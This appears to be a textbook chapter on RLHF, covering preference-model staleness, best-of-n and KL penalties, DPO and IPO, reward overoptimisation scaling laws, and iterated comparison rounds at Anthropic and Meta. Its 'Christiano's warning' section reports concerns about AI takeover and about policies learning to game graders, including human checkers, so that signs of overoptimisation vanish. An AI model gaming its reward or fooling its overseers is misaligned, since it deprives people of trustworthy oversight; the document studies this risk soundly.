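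One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. Simulated labellers compared clips of the robot's movements and chose between them according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the task's true reward as the score. The researchers varied how long the original policy trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. They repeated each setting ten times and trained five new policies with each frozen preference model. The original policies improved when they trained for longer, but the new policies got worse.

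The clips used in the comparisons may explain this. With 8 million steps, the original policy soon ran well, so most of the clips showed good running. The preference model learned to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but it was trained on few clips of the stages between flailing and running. Its scores were therefore unreliable for a new policy, which starts by flailing. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from flailing to good running.

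Another failure appeared in a simpler task, where an agent earned its reward by staying in one of two rooms. The original policy rarely went into the other room, so few comparisons constrained the scores there, and the network sometimes scored places in that room higher than anything in the correct one. Some new policies went straight there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging the scores of five separately trained networks removed these failures, because an accidental high score in one network was usually absent from the others.

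Both tasks were small, and the effect of longer training did not appear in the two-room task, so the causes may differ in language models. Still, the preference models that Malik and colleagues paired with an unrelated policy failed in a similar situation, where the policy's responses differed from those the models had learned to judge. A developer who needs only one policy can discard the preference model after training that policy and may never notice such a weakness. Before reusing the model for a different policy, the developer would have to train that policy for a while and ask people to judge its responses.

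## Using the scores to change behaviour, and knowing when to stop

A preference model can improve what users see without training the policy further. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This method is called *best-of-n* selection, where n is the number of responses, and it uses only the order of the scores.

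The drawback is that every request takes n responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports dialogue experiments in which quality stopped improving at about 128 responses per request, which is far too many for a busy chatbot. Developers therefore usually train the policy itself to give a good first response. They can do this with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate preference model. Too much optimisation with any of these methods can make the responses worse.

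### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Best-of-n leaves the reference policy unchanged, but the responses it selects have a different distribution from the policy's own. We can calculate the KL divergence between these two distributions exactly.

Rank everything the reference policy might write to a prompt from the lowest score to the highest, and let u be a response's position, from 0 to 1. A single response is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n lands below u only if all n responses do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density at u is n uⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the factor by which selection makes that response likelier. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor:

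KL = ∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and the formula assumes that no two responses have the same score. It gives 0.19 for the best of 2, 1.84 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ is never larger than n, so a mistaken score can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy writes a particular garbled response once in a million tries, and the preference model mistakenly gives it the top score. With n at 16, users will see it about once in 62,500 requests.

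### The penalised objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, which is why developers subtract the KL penalty. For one prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y, π_ref(y) for the reference policy's probability, s(y) for the score and β for the penalty weight. The objective is to maximise

J = Σ π(y) s(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

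The first sum is the average score and the second is the KL divergence. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(s(y)/β) and then divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(s(y)/β)

To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and solve for the score, which gives s(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting that into J cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

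J = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π*(y))

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same, so J is largest when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 50% each, their scores are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The better response's probability is multiplied by e², or 7.39, and the other's by 1. After renormalising, they have 88% and 12%. The objective is then 0.72, compared with 0.50 for the unchanged policy. Always giving the better response would lower it to 0.65, because moving the last 12 percentage points to that response adds more to the penalty than to the score. With β at 1 the split is 73% to 27%, and with β at 0.1 the worse response's probability is close to zero.

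The probability of the garbled response depends heavily on β. If its score is 5 points above those of all the other responses, its probability rises from one in a million to about 2% when β is 0.5, and to 99.8% when β is 0.25. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

A language model can write too many possible responses for anyone to calculate Z, so developers approach the solution step by step, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes a response, and its reward is the score minus a penalty, β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)). PPO then makes responses with better-than-expected rewards more likely. Liu and colleagues explain that PPO also limits the size of each update, typically by clipping the ratio between a response's new probability and its previous one. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, and only the penalty pulls the policy back towards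 the reference.

Some projects hardly use the penalty. For its 2022 assistant, Anthropic set β to 0.001, so a KL divergence of 100 reduced the policy's reward by a tenth of a point. The researchers thought the penalty might have been unnecessary.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO uses the same solution in reverse. If the best policy for a set of scores has a known form, then any policy can be read as the best policy for some set of scores, and those scores are

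s(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

We still can't calculate Z, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so Z cancels. The probability that a person prefers the chosen response c to the rejected response r becomes

P(c over r) = σ(β ln(π(c) / π_ref(c)) − β ln(π(r) / π_ref(r)))

The DPO loss is −ln of this probability, averaged over the comparisons. It is the ordinary preference-model loss with the policy's log-ratios in place of the scores. Training needs no separate preference model and no new responses from the policy.

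Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The gap is 0.5 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or 0.69, so the implied chance of the person's choice is two in three and the loss is 0.41. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had become half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making both responses rarer and other responses, which nobody has compared, more common. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list this "likelihood displacement" as a known failure of such methods and attribute it to the limits of a fixed dataset.

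DPO drops the preference model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption that a single score for each response explains people's choices. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and the penalised objective have the same best policy even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, provided that the best-fitting scores are finite. If no single score can describe people's choices, both methods go wrong in the same way.

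The equivalence holds only for the ideal solutions, and in practice the two methods give different results. Rafailov and colleagues trained summarisers on the Reddit comparisons from 2020 and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with ones written by people. DPO's summaries won 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which were not part of this training, DPO beat the human summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

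Some of this advantage may be due to weaknesses in the researchers' version of PPO. In a test with film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO got more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the true reward. PPO's lower reward in that case must have come from poor optimisation. The largest models had 6 billion parameters, small by today's standards.

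PPO has an advantage when the comparisons cover only some of the good responses. Because the policy keeps writing new responses and getting scores for them, it can find good ones that were missing from the data. DPO gets no direct signal about responses outside its dataset. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem showing that methods like DPO need data covering everything a policy might write, while PPO needs coverage only of what the best policy would write. They also report experiments in which PPO did better when the comparisons were not diverse.

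### When nearly everybody agrees

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object that DPO's KL penalty has no effect when the comparisons are one-sided. If every recorded choice favours response A over response B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite. Dividing that gap by the penalty weight β leaves it infinite, so the best policy never gives response B, however large β is.

Chance also produces many unanimous records. If people prefer A 80% of the time, three independent judgements will all favour A about half the time. In a typical collection of chatbot comparisons, each pair has a single judgement, so every record is unanimous.

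The scores also give too much weight to improvements in responses that already win almost every comparison. Raising a response's win rate against a fixed opponent from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 points to its score, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Most people would care far more about the second.

Their remedy, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), replaces the score in the objective with the response's average chance of winning against responses like those in the dataset. A chance can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. The training loss for each comparison becomes

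(ln(π(c) / π_ref(c)) − ln(π(r) / π_ref(r)) − 1/(2β))²

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, but the IPO loss is lowest when the gap is 1/(2β) and rises if the gap grows beyond that.

The table shows how often the best policy gives response A when the reference policy gives A and B equally often. IPO compares A with an equal mixture of A and B, so even if A always beats B, its average chance of winning is only 75%.

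| People who prefer A | DPO, β = 0.5 | DPO, β = 5 | IPO, β = 0.5 | IPO, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 57% | 65% | 51% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 71% | 73% | 52% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 52% |

The two methods measure quality in different units, so a given β doesn't mean the same thing for both. The important comparison is the last step down each column. With β at 5, raising agreement from 99% to 100% moves DPO from 71% to 100% but hardly changes IPO.

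The researchers confirmed this in small simulations. With three possible responses and one judgement per pair, DPO gave all its probability to the response that won both its comparisons, at every penalty weight they tried. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the weight was large. They didn't test language models, where developers stop training long before the probabilities reach these limits. The researchers also explain that a separate preference model is less vulnerable because regularisation keeps its scores finite. The model never quite fits the unanimous records, so the KL penalty still has an effect. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO enforces the penalty only at the final solution, while PPO applies it throughout training.

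### Why quality can fall while the score rises

A preference model scores some responses too high and others too low, but picking the highest-scoring responses favours those scored too high. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus a random error, both follow bell curves, and the errors have a quarter of the variance of true quality. Responses that score 2 points above the mean are then, on average, only 1.6 points better than the mean, and error accounts for the other 0.4 points.

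In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that such errors alone can't make quality fall. The response with the highest score still has the highest expected quality, though lower than its score suggests. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as the scores rise. This happens when the policy starts producing kinds of response that were rare in the comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the preference model may have learned that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding words after they have stopped helping. The researchers had seen optimised policies give very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

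Measuring the fall with people would have required a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used a gold model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter preference model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure true quality.

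One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answers a 12-million-parameter preference model selected as the number of candidates increased.

| Candidates | Selected answer | Preference model's score | Gold model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confused advice about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
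| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small model scored a tornado above the correct answer, a sponge. But the gold model was also wrong, because it scored a pothole above the sponge. Comparing a preference model with a gold model shows how the two models differ, which is only a stand-in for how the first differs from people's preferences.

### The two curves

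Averaged over many prompts, the results were much more regular. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the reference policy's quality at zero. The formulas that fitted best were

best-of-n: quality = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d (a − b ln d)

Here a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b describes how strongly the preference model's errors reduce it. Both values differ between the two methods and between preference models. Taking the square root of the KL divergence makes sense because, for small changes to a policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, while the score grows in proportion to the change. Anthropic's researchers also found that scores rose roughly linearly with d.

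Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and reaches a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and reaches b exp(a/b − 1). For example, with invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, which means picking from about 1,400 responses. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, reinforcement learning peaks at a KL divergence of 20. Lowering b to 0.3 raises the KL divergence at the peak to 106, so a modest improvement in the preference model can allow much more training.

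Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using selections from up to 1,000 responses, then tested it on selections from up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite.

The same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways that don't affect the score. It also reached a higher peak than best-of-n when the two were compared at equal preference-model scores. A developer therefore can't apply one method's stopping point to the other.

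Larger preference models did better. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed almost the same at every size, while b fell steadily. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, since models trained on fewer did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data did not improve quality, but a single pass over four times as much data clearly did. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, and its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

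DPO has no separate preference model to exploit, but too much optimisation can still make its outputs worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted DPO and similar methods. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

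### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

The best of N random draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so even if the labels were perfect and the policy could use any of these responses, it could do no better than pick the best of 2M. The comparisons provide no information to guide optimisation beyond that point. The useful KL divergence, K, should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, so doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 to K.

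They repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, which labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of responses to 1,000 prompts from Arena. For each preference model, they recorded the highest true quality that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses. With preference models of 0.6 billion parameters, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results show that returns diminish steeply but don't establish the exact formula. The pattern persisted when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

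They also tested the penalised objective by applying its exact solution to the 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt, and found the same pattern. However, they trained no policies with reinforcement learning and used no human judgements. The theory also assumes that people choose the pairs to compare without knowing anything about their quality. So the paper is good evidence that a fixed dataset supports only limited optimisation, but a developer can't determine the right KL divergence from ln M alone.

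### Splitting the comparisons in half

Anthropic's researchers tested for overoptimisation in 2022 without a gold model or new judgements. They divided their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate preference model on each. They then trained a policy to raise the first model's score and used the second model only to evaluate it. Both scores should rise if the policy was improving, but the second should lag behind if the policy was exploiting peculiarities of the first model.

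The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that they diverged, with the second model giving the lower score. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones, as in the results from gold models.

The test can miss errors that both halves of the data share. If labellers in both halves preferred confident answers with false details, both preference models will reward such answers, and their scores will rise together. This was a real concern, because the policies' Elo scores from crowdworkers fell short of the preference models' predictions. Quality may therefore stop improving before the two preference models diverge, so their divergence is the latest sensible time to become suspicious.

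### Remedies

A larger KL penalty is the most obvious remedy, but it may do no more than stop training early. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference. A strong penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference but didn't improve quality at any given distance. They caution that this result could depend on the training settings, and they used no penalty in their other reinforcement learning experiments.

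Early stopping works if the developer can tell where the peak is. Both Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues could find it because they had a gold model. In a real project, the developer needs judgements from people or from a preference model that the policy hasn't trained against.

An *ensemble* uses several preference models, trained from different starting points or on different data, and combines their scores. Suppose three models give one response 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, and another 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The second response has the higher average, 2.0 against 1.9, but its scores vary much more. A pessimistic rule that takes the lowest score ranks the first response higher, 1.8 against 0.5. Such a rule makes the policy less likely to move to responses for which the comparisons provide little evidence.

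Aouad and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which ensembles or pessimistic scores reduced the damage from overoptimisation. One of these, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, concluded that ensembles reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Like the split-data test, an ensemble misses mistakes that its models share, and models trained on similar comparisons share some mistakes. An ensemble helps most when the errors arise by chance during training, as in the two-room task, where averaging five networks removed the failures.

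The upper bound that Aouad and colleagues proved in 2026 applies to any way of using a given set of comparisons, so an ensemble can help a policy get closer to the bound but can't raise it. Raising it takes more comparisons, and the next step of the loop is to collect them on the policy's latest responses.

### When to stop

The clearest sign that training should stop is that people no longer prefer the new policy to an earlier version, even though its score has risen. Checking this takes a fair number of judgements. Even with 400 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 5 percentage points, so a small decline could easily go unnoticed. Developers can save versions of the policy throughout training, compare them afterwards and keep the best one, which is often not the last.

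Between these checks, cheaper measurements can show when to look more closely:

- The score from a preference model trained on separate comparisons flattens or falls while the training score rises.
- The policy's scores go beyond the range found in the comparisons, where nobody has tested the preference model.
- The KL divergence passes the point where quality peaked in earlier runs with the same method and a similar preference model.
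- Responses get steadily longer, or the same phrases turn up in answers to unrelated prompts.

None of these signs is proof by itself, since an improving policy should eventually score higher than anything in the old data, and some questions deserve longer answers. But they are reasons to collect human judgements when the signs appear instead of waiting until the end of the run.

### Christiano's warning

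Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper that brought deep neural networks to this method, used the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 to discuss where training on scores might lead. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, by which he meant that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop them. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports on the same lectures. The worry is that training rewards models for getting high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

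This goes well beyond a chatbot that writes too much, but it starts from the same gap between the score and what people want. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview held a few days later, in which Christiano expected better graders and fixes for gamed rewards to help for the next few generations of models. He thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

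In the experiments on overoptimisation, quality rose before it fell, and the decline followed curves that Gao and colleagues could partly predict. This gives some support to the view that the gap between score and quality is an engineering problem that developers can manage by measuring quality independently, collecting more comparisons and stopping in time.

That view depends on the independent measurement staying reliable. Gao and colleagues warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a preference model on purpose, and that their curves may no longer hold once policies can. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make overoptimisation worse, possibly catastrophically. If a policy learned to satisfy every grader it might meet, including the people who check its work, its scores and the results of those checks would improve together, and the usual signs of overoptimisation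 would not appear. We can't estimate how likely that is from the experiments with gold models, because the gold model's verdict was correct by definition.

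## Refining the objective in rounds of fresh comparisons

A fixed set of comparisons supports only a limited amount of optimisation. To go further, a developer has to ask people to compare responses from the current policy. Some developers have done this continuously while the policy trained, others once a week or every month or two. Each time, they also had to decide how much of the earlier work to keep.

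### Why a preference model goes stale

An invented example shows what goes wrong when a policy's responses move away from those people compared. Suppose people like answers of 100 words best, and the true score of an answer with L words is −(L − 100)² / 2,500. The first policy writes answers of 40 and 60 words, which have true scores of −1.44 and −0.64. The gap of 0.8 means people pick the longer answer 69% of the time. A preference model that awards a fixed 0.04 points per word fits these choices perfectly.

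The policy then trains against this model and learns to write 200-word answers. The model scores them 5.6 points above the 60-word answers, though they are actually 3.4 points worse. Held-out comparisons from the first round can't reveal the mistake, because they too contain only answers of 40 and 60 words. But if people compare the new policy's answers of 180 and 200 words, 81% pick the shorter one. A preference model flexible enough to fit a curve to both sets of choices would put the best length at 100 words.

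Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, measured how quickly a preference model can become outdated. They worked on Meta's chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and refitted their preference model whenever a new batch of comparisons arrived. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each version of the model picked the response annotators had preferred.

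| Trained on batches up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Every version did well on the batches it had trained on but little better than guessing on the next one. Refitting with the new batch raised accuracy on that batch without lowering it on the old ones. In a second kind of comparison, where annotators themselves chatted with the character, accuracy on later batches was only 50% to 55%. We can't attribute the whole drop to changes in the chatbot, because users' prompts may have changed too.

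Another approach is to keep the old comparisons and adapt the preference model to new text. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), researchers kept adapting a preference model to the policy's current responses during training, and the policy improved faster as measured by the true reward. This may help when the old standards still apply to unfamiliar text. In the answer-length example, though, the first comparisons contain no evidence that people dislike long answers, so people would have to make new comparisons.

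### Asking people while the policy trains

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training by running three processes at the same time, none of which waited for the others. In the first, the policy controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game and learned to earn more of the reward predicted by the preference model. The second picked pairs of clips from this behaviour and asked a person to compare them. The third refitted the preference model to the answers and passed the new version back to the first.

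Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. They could choose either clip, call a tie or say they couldn't tell. A tie counted as half a win for each clip, and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per second of video. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers looked for the shortest length that avoided this problem.

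The preference model scored each step in a clip, and the clip's score was the sum. If one clip has 25 steps worth 0.10 each and another has 25 worth 0.06, their totals are 2.5 and 1.5, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first clip a 73% chance of being preferred. Judgements about whole clips therefore produced a reward for every step the policy took.

The researchers changed the formula slightly by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time:

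P(A over B) = 0.9 × σ(s(A) − s(B)) + 0.05

Under the ordinary formula, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in scores grows. But a contractor can press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Allowing for random answers matters most for such slips. If a contractor picks a clip that the model scores 5 points below the other, the ordinary loss pushes the scores towards that choice with a strength of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. With the allowance, the push is only 0.11, because a slip is now the more likely explanation.

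On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy. The rate of new comparisons then fell to half its starting level by 2 million frames of experience and to a third by 4 million. The high starting rate gave the policy a usable reward early on, and the slowdown left some comparisons for behaviour that appeared later. On the Atari games, the preference model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones would carry enough weight.

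#### What a few hours of answers achieved

To measure success, the researchers used tasks with a known reward and hid it from the learner, including by blacking out the score on the Atari screen. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated, error-free ones, depending on the task.

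Human answers worked better than the simulated ones on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. Contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped more than the bonus for staying upright in the task's own reward.

The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. In Enduro, a racing game, a learner acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns any reward. The contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the learner trained on their comparisons beat one trained on the true reward with a similar algorithm. In Qbert, the learner trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each of these results from human comparisons comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

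The researchers then taught behaviours that had no existing reward. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. An Enduro player learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them after about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and knew what they wanted, so contractors might have needed more.

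#### The Pong player that never scored

To test whether timing mattered, the researchers repeated the experiments but collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The policies did poorly, and some behaved bizarrely. Careless labelling can't explain this, because the researchers used simulated answers.

The clearest case was Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth. Some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers explain that the preference model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained player misses most balls and almost never wins a point, so the model probably learned much more about missing than about scoring from the early clips.

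When the comparisons arrived throughout training, the same method needed only 3,300 simulated answers to perform nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong. The researchers concluded that human feedback generally has to be interleaved with the policy's training.

### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Pausing a language model's training every few seconds for human feedback is difficult, so Bai and colleagues worked in rounds, roughly once a week for about five weeks. In each round, crowdworkers compared responses from the latest policies, and the researchers added these comparisons to all the earlier ones. They call this "online" training, but they trained new preference models and policies each round instead of updating the previous week's.

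The rounds were meant to fix the preference models' weakness at high scores, where data was scarce, by collecting comparisons of responses from policies trained to get high scores. These comparisons contained many more high-scoring responses than the earlier ones, as measured by the final preference model.

RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, so if both responses to a prompt come from the latest policy, they may be almost identical, and a choice between them provides little information. The researchers therefore had crowdworkers compare responses from several policies at once, taken from different rounds and points in training. Comparing versions directly also showed whether the policies were improving.

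#### Falling accuracy as a sign of progress

The final preference model picked the preferred response in 74% of test pairs from the original assistant, 70% of those from best-of-n selection, and 67% of those from the RLHF policies. The model had trained on all three kinds of data, so it was not stale. Its accuracy fell because the responses were better, which made the pairs harder to judge.

Meta's results support this explanation. For *Llama 2* (2023), a report on an early family of open chatbots, annotators recorded how strongly they preferred one response. Meta's helpfulness model matched their choices on 80.7% of pairs in which one response was "significantly better" but only 54.7% of pairs in which the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. Anthropic also had fewer comparisons from its RLHF policies than from the other sources, which may have contributed to the drop it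 saw.

A developer can't judge a round by the preference model's accuracy alone, because a drop may mean either that the model is out of date or that the policy has improved and its responses are harder to tell apart. To find out which, the developer can refit the model on some of the new comparisons and test it on the rest. Accuracy should recover if the model was out of date, as it did for Meta's character chatbots, but stay low if the policy has improved.

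#### The equal-sized test

Crowdworkers clearly preferred Anthropic's iterated policies to those trained only on earlier data, but the iterated policies had also benefited from about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. To remove these advantages, Bai and colleagues trained two new policies for helpfulness with identical settings. One used a preference model trained on about 44,000 comparisons of the original assistant's responses. The other used a preference model trained on the same number of comparisons, about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers compared versions saved during both runs and clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

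This is good evidence that the same number of comparisons is more useful when some of them cover better responses. It doesn't show how much the weekly rounds contributed, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n selection, which doesn't require retraining the policy. The crowdworkers also changed during the project. The researchers think the crowdworkers' quality probably improved, so some of the benefit may have come from better judgements instead of better responses.

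### Rounds at Meta and elsewhere

Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. According to the *Llama 2* paper, a preference model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy changes, so the team gathered comparisons from the latest version before training the next. The team also set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing.

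Up to the fourth version, the team used best-of-n selection instead of PPO and trained the policy to imitate the selected responses. For the first three versions, these responses came only from the version immediately before. The third version was better overall but worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. The team then added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data and reports, without giving figures, that this fixed the problem. The policy had lost the skill because its training examples no longer covered it well enough, not because the comparisons had become stale.

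Meta went through six rounds of fresh comparisons for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how annotators compared responses from two different models at a time, with some models specialised in particular skills such as programming. The team made the prompts harder as the models improved, which kept the comparisons focused on what the models still did badly.

The Llama 3 team trained its preference model on every usable comparison collected so far, but trained the policy mainly on the latest batches. The policy was trained with DPO, which directly raises or lowers the probability of the responses in the dataset. Older batches contained weaker models' responses, which the current policy might hardly ever write.

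Annotators for Llama 3 could also edit the response they had chosen, which produced a ranking with the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Even when both original responses were bad, the edit added one that people preferred.

#### A limit on the size of each step

Nie and colleagues describe later rounds in unusual detail. Between January 2024 and April 2025, they trained 15 versions of Meta's character chatbots, eight of them after the public launch. Annotators compared responses by how engaging they were, and these choices supplied the main part of the reward. The team then gave each new version to a random group of users for a week and measured how many people used the chatbot and how much they used it. Seven of the eight versions released after launch did better than the ones they replaced.

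Version 12 was the exception. A preference model trained on conversations with users favoured its responses over the previous version's in 70.7% of cases, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A second model, trained on conversations with internal testers, favoured them in only 43.7%. Among real users, use per person fell by 2.9%, and the number of users hardly changed. The policy had overoptimised the first model's score, and its responses had also become full of emoji.

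Nie and colleagues responded by limiting how much each round could raise the score. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% over the previous version, as judged by the preference model, and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.62, and version 12's 70.7% corresponds to a gap of 0.88. If a policy stays below the limit, people judge its new responses before it has moved far from those they have already judged. The next three versions kept to the limit, and use went up again. That is encouraging, but the threshold is based on one clear failure and a few successes, so another project would have to find its own.

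Prompts can go out of date as well. The team trained two policies from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version of the chatbot and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. People given the first policy used the chatbot 10.6% more on average than people given the second. In a long conversation, the prompt includes the chatbot's own earlier replies, so old prompts contain replies that the current policy wouldn't give.

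The rounds also exposed mistakes in the preference model. For example, it favoured English replies even when a user had written in Hindi, and the chatbot often answered these users in English. The team collected extra comparisons to correct this bias and added training examples based on the failures. On a set of difficult cases, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

These gains are all in engagement, which is a questionable measure of what people want. Someone may chat for longer because the chatbot is better company or because it is harder to stop using, and usage measurements don't distinguish the two. Better-chosen comparisons can bring a policy closer to the objective in the question without improving the objective itself.

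*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that companies rarely run RLHF only once and keep updating the comparisons, preference models, test prompts and safety policies.

### What to carry over to the next round

Before each new round, a developer has to decide which comparisons to train on, which preference models to use and where the policy should start. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the main options in a simulation where a gold model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their preference models had 70 or 160 million.

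In each of four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model supplied the preferences. The researchers then trained a preference model and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps, with a very small KL penalty. They repeated nearly every variant eight times with different random seeds and tested the results on 2,000 new instructions.

#### Old comparisons

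The researchers compared training on only the newest comparisons, on all comparisons collected so far, and on a sample from all rounds that was no larger than a single round. Training on all comparisons worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. After the first round, true quality collapsed at KL divergences above about 200, but by the fourth round all three options prevented this.

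By then, the preference model trained on all the comparisons had four times as much data as the others. The extra data probably explains most of its advantage, since the model trained on the mixed sample did only slightly better than the one trained on the newest comparisons alone.

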